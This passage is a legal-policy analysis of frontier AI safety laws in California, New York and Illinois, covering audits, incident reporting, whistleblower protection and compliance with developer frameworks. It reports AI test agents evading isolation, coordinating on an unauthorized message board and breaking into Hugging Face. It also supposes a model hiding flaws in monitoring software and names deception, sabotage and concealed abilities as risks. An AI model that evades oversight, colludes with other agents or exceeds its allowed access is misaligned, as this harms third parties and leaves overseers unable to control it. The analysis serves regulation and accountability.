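This reply is more convincing for manipulation than for cyberattacks. California and New York clearly consider a cyberattack that does over $1 billion in damage grave enough to regulate, because they include it when the model acts alone. The damage is the same when a person supervises the attack. The laws are meant to make developers assess what their models could contribute to. Distinguishing between the two cases might make sense if the laws assigned blame instead, since the person supervising is plainly responsible.

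The opposite criticism is that the definition makes companies plan for events that may never happen. In July 2025, the Chamber of Progress called an earlier version vague. The California working group described the evidence on biological attacks and loss of control as growing but inconclusive, and the legislature wrote only that "there is concern" about such risks. Nobody has good data on how often a model will evade control and kill more than 50 people, so a company's estimate of that risk may be little better than a guess.

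The requirement that a risk be foreseeable and material partly answers this objection, because a developer need not plan for every disaster someone can imagine. Taking a risk seriously that proves unlikely also adds only a modest burden, since the developer has to assess the risk and describe its approach, but the laws do not make it withhold the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows that most developers with published frameworks were already examining weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behavior.

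Both criticisms have some merit. The definition includes loss of control, for which the evidence is still uncertain, but excludes cyberattacks in which a criminal directs the model, even though these require no new kind of AI behavior. Adding expert-level help with cyberattacks to the weapons provision would fix the clearest gap without extending the law to elections or discrimination.

California has no regular process for considering such a change, because the Department of Technology's annual review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53 also does not adjust its $1 billion threshold for inflation, whereas SB 1047 would have adjusted its $500 million threshold. New York's new office could recommend a new definition in its annual reports.

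## Duties that go beyond developers' frameworks

Developers' frameworks covered tests and safeguards at length but included much less about how anyone outside the company would learn that something had gone wrong. Lawmakers tried to fill this gap with independent audits, regular reports on models used inside the company, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require both kinds of report. SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers, but the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection. Neither law requires an audit, but a similar law that Illinois enacted in July 2026 does.

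### Outside evaluators and auditors

An outside evaluator tests a model, while an auditor checks whether the company has met its obligations. Suppose a company promises in its framework that virologists will question every new model before its release. The virologists are evaluators. An auditor would ask who they were, when they saw the model and what the company did about their findings.

Developers had mostly left both kinds of check to their own discretion. SB 1047 would have required them to hire an auditor to assess their compliance with the bill, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in September 2025. Such an audit would have been difficult because compliance included taking reasonable care, which an auditor cannot confirm with a checklist.

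In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a simpler audit requirement to SB 53. Each year, an outside auditor would have checked whether a large developer was following its own protocol. The committee delayed the requirement until 2030 to give the "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow.

Wiener removed the audit in September, and the committee listed this first among the changes that answered opponents' concerns. The published letters don't show which opponents wanted it removed. The main trade associations wrote on July 12, four days before the committee's hearing on the audit amendment. They wrote again after Wiener removed the audit, and the excerpt of that letter in the committee's analysis doesn't mention the audit.

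The final act, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires only disclosure about outside evaluators. A large frontier developer must describe in its framework its approach to using them, and must state in each transparency report "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The July version would have required a developer to publish the results of outside assessments, how much access the evaluators had before release and for how long, whether they were independent, and any limits on what they could tell the public or the government.

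Under the final text, a company could write that two outside organizations tested its model before release. It would not have to add that they had only three days and had agreed not to publish their findings. A company that rarely uses outside evaluators could probably meet the framework requirement by stating that it rarely uses them.

New York's legislature seems to have dropped an audit requirement too. An earlier version of the RAISE Act, A6453-A, included one. The Assembly's next version, whose text the legislature passed in June 2025, contains neither the requirement nor a reason for removing it, and the act that Hochul signed doesn't require an audit either. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* lists audit obligations among the act's duties, but it incorrectly presents A6453-A as the signed law.

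### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It uses the same computation and revenue thresholds as California and New York. The act requires a framework that covers subjects such as risk assessment, mitigations, cybersecurity, governance and internal use (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The rules for reviewing and updating the framework also match California's.

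The main addition is Illinois's audit requirement. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives its starting date as 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. California's abandoned audit requirement would have started two years later, in 2030.

Law firms disagree about what the auditor must check under Illinois's act. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes an examination of "model risks and mitigations". Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes an audit of compliance with the act's framework requirements, and Wilson Sonsini agrees. An auditor examining risks could report that a company's test for biological weapons was too easy, while one checking compliance might report only that the company had run the test it promised. The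 compliance reading is more likely, since the act otherwise leaves developers to choose their own tests.

If the audit covers only compliance, its value will depend on how specific the framework is. An auditor can check a promise to have five virologists test a model for two weeks, but can hardly check a promise to consult experts where appropriate.

The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer still hires the auditor, as companies do for financial audits, but AI safety doesn't have standards as settled as those accountants have developed over a long time. The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report. The full report goes to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency, according to the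 National Law Review.

Illinois's audit could also help enforce the other states' laws. If a company publishes one framework for all three states, the Illinois auditor will check the same promises that California and New York require the company to keep. California's Attorney General could learn from a public summary of the audit that the company had broken a promise.

California has passed laws on who may audit AI systems but still doesn't require large frontier developers to hire an auditor. In November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that the state would need to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Congress might act before California does. The FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced on 23 July 2026, would require independent audits under a single national standard.

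### Models used inside the company

A company can use a new model for its own programming and research long before it offers the model to customers. There may be no transparency report during that time, because developers must publish one only when they deploy a model. SB 53 therefore requires separate reports on internal use. The Assembly's privacy committee considered these reports particularly important because "the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment".

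Suppose a company uses an unreleased model to write most of its software, including the programs that monitor its other models. If the model hid a flaw in those programs, the company might not notice when a later model misbehaved. The public could not have noticed the problem either, because no customer would have used either model.

Some developers' frameworks, such as OpenAI's, already covered internal use to some extent, but METR's common elements included neither internal use nor regular reports to a government. This part of SB 53 therefore required something new of most companies.

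SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, by default every three months. The office runs an online portal for these summaries and incident reports, linked from its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

The words "any assessment" leave a gap, because a developer that assessed nothing in a quarter would have nothing to summarize. The developer must explain in its framework how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use, and it must follow that framework. But if the framework calls for only one assessment a year, three of the four quarterly summaries could be empty.

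Wiener made these summaries confidential in September 2025, but the trade associations still worried that criminals or foreign governments might steal them from the state. The act requires the office to take "all necessary precautions" and to limit access to staff with a specific need to know.

Confidentiality helps because a company may tell an emergency agency about a weakness that it would never put on its website. But it leaves the public with almost no information. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the office's annual report has to cover only incidents. The act expressly lets the office share incident reports with the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but that provision does not mention the summaries. The New York State Senate's text lets New York's office share both incident reports and summaries with other government bodies.

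### What counts as a critical safety incident

California and New York define a critical safety incident identically. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
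- a frontier model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it

Under SB 53, only deception by a model can count as a critical safety incident before anyone has suffered harm. If spies steal the weights of a company's most dangerous model, the company does not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until someone is hurt. The July 2025 version of the bill would have required a report of the theft itself. It also covered loss of control that damaged property, and deception that did not show any increase in catastrophic risk.

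The narrower definition affects even urgent cases. The duty to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours applies only to a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Assembly's privacy committee gave the example of a company discovering that its model had helped someone develop a biological weapon. If nobody has released the weapon, there may be no harm yet, so the discovery would not clearly be a critical safety incident and the act would not clearly require the company to call the police.

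California gives developers 15 days to report a less urgent incident after discovering it. New York's 72 hours can start once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to delay a report by continuing to investigate. Under California's law, a developer could argue that it had only suspected an incident and not yet discovered one.

The trade associations objected that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days. This is true of most serious incidents, but the developer has to report only the date, a short description, why the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and can amend the report later.

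Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Officials in both can share the reports with other parts of government, though California's must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. The first public information may come from the annual report that California's Office of Emergency Services sends to the legislature and the governor. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* page lists it as due on 1 January 2027. New York's first report is due a year later. Both states' annual reports must combine the incidents and leave out companies' names, but there are so few frontier developers that readers may be able to guess which company was involved.

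### The Hugging Face breach

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

OpenAI had been testing the agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks and was supposed to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorized. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

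SB 53 was already in force, and OpenAI is almost certainly a frontier developer. If the agents ran on a frontier model, did OpenAI have to report the breach to California?

There is no sign that the breach killed or injured anyone or caused anything close to $1 billion in damage. So it doesn't seem to qualify as harm from a catastrophic risk, or as an injury from stolen weights or loss of control. OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had used deception in the way the act describes.

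OpenAI probably can't rely on the act's exclusion for tests, even though the agents were taking part in one. The exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke deception of the developer, and this one measured hacking ability.

The breach also had to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, and hundreds of agents had attacked a real company without anyone telling them to. Agents with a different aim could use the same skills and coordination to do far more harm, so OpenAI would not be very convincing if it replied that agents curious about a scoring system are far from causing $1 billion in damage.

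The hardest question is whether the agents deceived OpenAI. They got around its controls by communicating when they were supposed to be isolated. If they disguised their messages or gave false accounts of what they were doing, OpenAI probably had to report the breach. If they only used a channel they found open, they evaded a control without deceiving anyone, and OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that it did not have to report it. But the act does not define "deceptive techniques", so a court might treat even secretly using a forbidden channel as deception.

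If the duty applied and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its report was due by 4 August. There appears to be no public record of whether it filed one, but the state keeps such reports confidential, so the lack of a record is little evidence either way. OpenAI could also have reported the breach voluntarily, and Hugging Face could have reported it through the portal for members of the public. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to review reports from the public.

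New York's law did not apply because its final text does not take effect until January 2027. The table shows how that text and earlier drafts in both states would have applied to the breach.

| Text | Most relevant rule | Would the breach count? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 | Loss of control that causes damage to "rights in money or property" | Probably, if it cost Hugging Face money | 15 days |
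| SB 53, final | Deception that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Unclear | 15 days |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Autonomous behavior that no user requested, or a critical failure of controls, if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Very probably | 72 hours |
| RAISE Act, final | The same as SB 53 | Unclear | 72 hours |

New York's first text fits the breach best. The agents did something nobody had asked them to do, and OpenAI's isolation failed. Together these facts are good evidence of an increased risk. OpenAI's finding of 20 July would have given it a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, so the company would have had to tell the state by 23 July.

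The legislature wrote in SB 53 that incident reports should keep public authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks". An attack by hundreds of AI agents on another company is such a risk, and the duty to report it should not depend on whether the agents were deceptive or merely disobedient. Adding autonomous attacks on other people's computers to the definition of a reportable incident would be unlikely to overwhelm officials with trivial reports, the concern that led the California working group to start narrowly.

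Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also think California needs to make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. They cite models gaining unauthorized access to external databases as evidence that risks once considered hypothetical have become real. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require reports of critical incidents within 24 hours. Another House bill from the same day, the AI Kill Switch Act, would also require developers to preserve the technical records that investigators need.

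### Whistleblowers in California

If a company wrongly decides that it has nothing to report, the state may find out only from an employee. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can make a report if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety.

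SB 53's whistleblower protection applies at every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. It covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, the employee's managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. It does not cover reports to journalists or to the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the company's own incident reports. An employee who reported to that office would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

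If a safety researcher at OpenAI had good reason to think that the company should have reported the Hugging Face breach but had not, she could have told the Attorney General, and OpenAI could not legally have punished her. A contractor who had helped run the same test would not have had this protection.

The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have protected contractors too. It would have barred developers from using contracts to stop outside firms that assess catastrophic risk from speaking to the Attorney General. Wiener removed the protection for contractors in September. The Assembly's privacy committee pointed out that this left auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, without protection. They are among the people most likely to know that a company has misdescribed its tests.

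Employees outside safety work are better protected than contractors. California's general whistleblower law already protects employees who report lawbreaking, and SB 53 confirms that this includes violations of the act. An engineer in another department could therefore rely on that law to report that the company had broken its framework. But an engineer who reported a model as dangerous might have no protection if the company had followed its framework.

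A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She has to show that her report probably contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can stop the retaliation while the case continues and award attorney's fees if she wins.

When an employee uses a large frontier developer's anonymous internal channel, the company must update that employee every month and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person.

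SB 53 and Illinois's law both require monthly updates and quarterly summaries, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents these as going beyond California's law. Covered employees in both states can also use a state hotline, which in Illinois is the Attorney General's workplace rights hotline. California is stronger on lawsuits, since Illinois's act expressly rules out private ones, according to Wilson Sonsini.

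The trade associations argued that California's existing laws were enough, but those laws mainly protected reports of illegal conduct, and much of what could go wrong at an AI company is legal. The associations also argued that "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective, and researchers do disagree about which experiments are dangerous.

### Why New York has no whistleblower provision

An early version of the RAISE Act protected both employees and contractors, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. New York's legislature removed these protections from the version it passed in June 2025. In September, the California Assembly's privacy committee still described them as part of the bill, citing a superseded version, A6453-A.

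The chapter amendment did not restore the whistleblower protections, although it replaced almost all of New York's bill with California's text. SB 53 put its rules on frameworks and incidents in California's business code and its whistleblower rules in the labor code, and New York copied only the business code provisions. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) lists the sections of the final law, and none concerns whistleblowers.

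Neither the June bill nor the amendment gives a reason why the final text lacks the protection. Lawmakers may have thought New York's general employment law was sufficient, or they may have given up the provision in negotiations. Employees in New York keep whatever protection that law gives them. The RAISE Act may strengthen that protection indirectly, because from January 2027 a large frontier developer that breaks its own framework will also be breaking the law.

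## What it means to comply with a framework the developer wrote

Until 2026, an American AI company that ignored its own safety framework risked embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit for misleading customers, but no American law specifically required it to follow the framework. SB 53 now requires this, so how much the act requires of a company depends largely on what the company wrote.

### Following the framework and telling the truth about it

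The statute, which Public.Law reproduces, requires a large frontier developer to "implement" its framework and to "comply with" it. Suppose a company promises that an outside security firm will spend ten days attacking the safeguards of every new model before its release. The company implements this promise by hiring the firm and making the test part of its release process, and complies by completing all ten days of testing on each model. If it then released one model after four days of testing, it would have implemented the promise without complying with it.

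The act separately bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they have implemented or followed their frameworks. The ban covers any statement, so an executive's interview or social media post could violate it, just as an official report could.

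A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who repeats the testing team's report that the ten-day test took place would probably be protected, even if the team was wrong. If she honestly believed the test had taken place but had never asked, a court might find her statement unreasonable.

This exception applies only to statements. A company that skips a test because it honestly misread its framework has still failed to comply, though a court could consider the mistake when setting the penalty.

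Companies may redact their published frameworks where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the removed text for five years. A redacted promise is presumably still binding, but no outsider could tell whether the company had kept it. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not let the Attorney General request the full text, so he would have to use his general investigative powers to obtain it.

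A company can also change its promises, and even weaken them, without the state's permission. But it must publish a justification within 30 days of a material change. That justification is a statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, so the company could violate the ban on false statements if it claimed that its tests had shown a safeguard to be unnecessary when it had run no such tests.

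The table applies these rules to the company that promised a ten-day test.

| What the company does | Likely result under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Releases a model after four days of testing and admits it | Broken promise |
| Releases a model after four days and reports ten | Broken promise and false statement |
| Completes the ten days but conceals that the firm found a way to get catastrophic help from the model | False statement, even though it ran the promised test |
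| Changes the framework to require four days, releases a model after four days, and publishes the change with its reasons within 30 days | Lawful |
| Releases a model after four days and changes the framework a week later | Broken promise, because the new rule came too late |

Even in the lawful case, a company could mislead customers if it said it followed its published framework after changing the framework but before publishing the change. An investigator would also want dated records, since a company accused of breaking a promise has a reason to claim that it had already changed the promise.

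### Penalties and who may sue

According to AGORA's copy of the act, a large frontier developer can face a penalty for failing to publish or send a compliant document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to comply with its own framework. Singer and Phillips-Robins mention only reporting failures and false statements in their summary of enforcement, leaving out the penalty for failing to comply with the framework.

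California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and the amount depends on severity. The act does not specify how to count violations. Releasing three models without a promised test would probably count as three violations, but using one untested model inside the company for 60 days could count as one or 60.

From January 2027, New York's maximum penalty will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The chapter amendment cut these figures from $10 million and $30 million, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*.

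These penalties are small for the companies involved. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have a framework duty, so California's maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any of them. For a developer with annualized revenue of $50 billion, it would be 0.002%, and New York's $3 million penalty would be 0.006%. Even a hundred violations at California's maximum would total 0.2% of that developer's annual revenue.

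In each state, only the Attorney General can sue for the act's penalties. But SB 53 preserves the remedies available under other laws. Under one such law, California's Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff who had lost money or property could argue that breaking SB 53 was an unlawful business practice and ask a court to stop it. The company would reply that the legislature meant to leave enforcement to the Attorney General. The plaintiff has a reasonable argument, because SB 53 reserves only its own penalties to the Attorney General, but the question appears to be untested.

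In November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they argue that the companies have no reliable way to control their AI systems and ask for court orders rather than money.

A court order could matter much more to a developer than a $1 million penalty, because it could change how the company tests its models. SB 53 does not mention such orders, so the Attorney General would also have to seek one under another law. Publicity might hurt the developer too. The nonprofits' complaint cites a registration statement that Anthropic had filed before selling shares to the public, and investors in such a company would probably want to know if a court found that it had broken its safety promises.

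### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent dispute over compliance with a framework began five weeks after SB 53 took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI wrote in the system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that this was the first launch it had treated as High capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, "activating the associated safeguards". It added that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold.

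Fortune (2026) reported that, under the framework, OpenAI had promised not to release a model rated High before putting safeguards in place. One group of safeguards, for misalignment, is meant to catch a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these misalignment safeguards. OpenAI responded that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The company had tried to clarify the wording in the system card by explaining that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended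 periods.

OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated long-range autonomy. It relied on proxy tests and the judgment of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, read the documents and thought the wording was not ambiguous.

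To decide whether OpenAI broke the law, a court would first have to determine what the framework required. If every model rated High for cybersecurity needed misalignment safeguards, OpenAI broke its promise unless it had them in place. If only autonomous models needed them, the dispute would be a technical one about what GPT-5.3-Codex could do, and the Attorney General would have to rebut the judgment of OpenAI's own experts.

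Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, which would favor the Midas Project's reading. But a framework is not a contract, and courts also hesitate to penalize a company for breaking an unclear rule. OpenAI both wrote the rule and faces the penalty, so it is hard to predict which principle would prevail.

If the clarification in the system card merely explained what the framework had always meant, OpenAI did not need to do anything else. If it narrowed the promise, it was probably a material modification, and OpenAI had until 7 March to publish a modified framework with a justification. OpenAI admitted that the wording was ambiguous, which makes the first reading plausible, but the explanation looks convenient because it appeared only with the release.

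A later article, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models* (Nolan, 2026), described the misalignment safeguards as protections for when OpenAI uses a model heavily for its own research. If that is right, a breach could have happened inside the company before the public release.

The good-faith exception would help OpenAI only with its statements. OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". If a court rejected the company's reading of the framework, that statement might still be lawful because the company believed it and had some basis for it, but the failure to apply the safeguards would be a violation.

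The Attorney General would also have to show that GPT-5.3-Codex was a frontier model and that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's legally binding framework. Nolan treated the framework's commitments as binding in February but called the document voluntary in July. The Preparedness Framework is binding under SB 53 only if OpenAI used or incorporated it to satisfy the act, instead of relying on a separate compliance framework.

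In February, the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. There appears to be no public record of any action over GPT-5.3-Codex since then. This does not show that OpenAI complied, because the office may have investigated privately or decided the case was too uncertain to bring.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

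In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, Anthropic openly dropped its pledge to pause training if a model became too dangerous for its safeguards.

If the policy was Anthropic's framework under SB 53, this change was plainly a material modification, and Anthropic had to publish the new policy and a justification within 30 days. It did not have to replace the pledge with something equally protective or show that the change was safe. If Anthropic was using a separate compliance framework, the 30-day rule applied only to that document and any parts of the policy it incorporated.

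The act places some limits on a rewrite. A framework must still describe the developer's approach to all ten required topics, so a company cannot delete its section on capability thresholds. But pausing development is not one of those topics, which is why Anthropic could lawfully remove the pledge.

If the pledge was part of the binding framework, Anthropic had to follow it while it was in force. If a model had met the conditions for a pause in January 2026, Anthropic would have had to stop training or change the policy before continuing. Removing the pledge afterwards would not have excused continued training. Once the new version took effect, Anthropic could train the same model without pausing, as long as it did not tell the public it would still pause.

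Letting companies weaken their frameworks allows them to drop a safeguard that looked useful in 2024 but turns out to be pointless, and a company that could never withdraw a promise would make very few. But a company may also abandon a promise because keeping it has become expensive, which is the situation the promise was meant for. SB 53 leaves it to customers, employees and lawmakers to object.

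### The state's lawsuit against OpenAI

In September 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation into OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, and he served a subpoena at the end of the month. The California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) also describes a broader effort to monitor the AI industry's compliance with state law. Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026) reports that Bonta said at around the same time that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

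California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control, although its safeguards were inadequate. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and that it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

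Those allegations closely resemble violations of SB 53's ban on false statements and its duty to follow a framework. But Bonta's two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, and the title page cites only the laws behind those claims. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that he is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is 400 times that amount.

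Bonta has not publicly explained this choice, but the other laws have clear advantages. Under them, he can ask a court to make OpenAI change how it tests its models and return profits from unlawful conduct. He also avoids arguments about whether the models were frontier models, whether the risk was catastrophic and what the framework promised. A court could still consider SB 53 through the Unfair Competition Law's ban on unlawful practices.

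The case also shows how little an outsider may learn even with a subpoena. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered the subpoena with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and published detailed reports. He also said the suit singled OpenAI out for a problem every major laboratory had identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

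There is no public record of anyone seeking or paying a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. New York's Attorney General cannot enforce the amended RAISE Act until January 2027.

### The incentive to write vague promises

If one company promises ten days of testing for a new model, another promises "appropriate" testing, and both test for four days, only the first has clearly broken its framework. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the first company to adopt the second's vaguer wording.

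The incentive is especially awkward because it penalizes the more informative company. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of a particular failure because OpenAI's framework was specific. A company that had promised only to manage cyber risk responsibly would have been much harder to accuse. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project complains that developers write the standards by which others grade them.

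Even a fairly specific promise can be open to dispute, such as OpenAI's promise to halt development at its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model could reach that threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help, or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

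After the attack on Hugging Face, Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that a plain reading suggested OpenAI's models had reached the Critical threshold, but acknowledged that the phrase "all severity levels" might require more serious flaws than the models had exploited. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. Johnston had a stronger case on long-range autonomy. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days, so OpenAI could hardly repeat its February defense.

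Public scrutiny gives companies some reason to be specific. Researchers can compare frameworks and criticize the empty ones, and a customer choosing between two models may prefer the developer that explains its tests. A vague framework can also cause problems inside the company, since staff may not know what to do when a test goes badly. But scrutiny works best on companies that care about their reputation for safety, and they are the most likely to write detailed frameworks anyway.

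Scrutiny is also a poor way to discover whether a company kept its promises. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the act has no systematic way to verify compliance. The group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute supports that view, because it began when an outside group compared two documents that OpenAI had chosen to publish.

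California officials could reduce the incentive to be vague by explaining how much detail they expect. A 2025 Lawfare article argued that the Attorney General and other officials should settle ambiguous terms in the state's new AI laws before they took effect, to encourage good-faith compliance and give courts a standard. More than ten months after SB 53 took effect, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still listed the level of detail in frameworks among the choices facing the state.

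With little effort, officials could issue simple guidance saying that a framework must state what triggers each safeguard, including whether two conditions have to occur together. OpenAI would then have had to settle what its rule meant before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, and the only remaining question would have been how autonomous the model was. The guidance would not be binding, but a company that ignored it would risk a court later finding that its framework was not a "compliant document".

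New York's new office could require such detail in a binding regulation, but a company could still replace a demanding promise with a weak one that is equally detailed.

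## The frameworks companies published to satisfy SB 53

When SB 53 took effect, each large developer had to decide whether to use its existing safety framework to comply with the law. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote a second document for the law and kept the first as a voluntary policy. This lets them choose which of their promises California can enforce. xAI appears to use a single document for both purposes.

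### Who published what

Anthropic was the first major company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before the law took effect. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) explained that the new framework would serve for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain "our voluntary safety policy".

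xAI followed on 30 December. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) sets out its general approach to significant risks and states near the beginning that the document complies with SB 53. A later edition, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June.

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, more than four months after SB 53 began requiring developers to publish a framework. OpenAI says the document is both its frontier AI framework under California's law and the public summary of the safety framework it needs under the EU's Code of Practice. Between January and May, the company must have relied on another document, probably its Preparedness Framework. The February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned that framework's wording.

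It is less clear which documents Google and Meta rely on. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, credits both with updating their frameworks. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, misalignment and internal use, and Meta's explains in more detail how the company identifies risks. The law may not have caused these changes, since Google DeepMind had added manipulation and misalignment by September 2025, the month Newsom signed SB 53.

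METR's comparison shows that Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia also had frameworks before the law, but it is hard to tell from public information whether SB 53 covers these companies.

| Company | Document | Relation to its developer framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025 | Separate; the Responsible Scaling Policy stays voluntary |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Separate; the Preparedness Framework continues alongside it |
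| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, December 2025 and June 2026 | Apparently the same document |
| Google DeepMind | Updated Frontier Safety Framework | A revised edition; legal role unclear |
| Meta | Updated safety framework | A revised edition; legal role unclear |

### Which promises California can enforce

If a company uses the same document as its voluntary safety policy and its SB 53 framework, the law makes every promise in it binding. Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly named narrower documents as their SB 53 frameworks, so promises that appear only in their voluntary policies are probably not enforceable under SB 53.

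Since April 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and help choose its board. Unless the framework Anthropic published to satisfy SB 53 contains the same rule, the company could refuse such a request without violating that framework.

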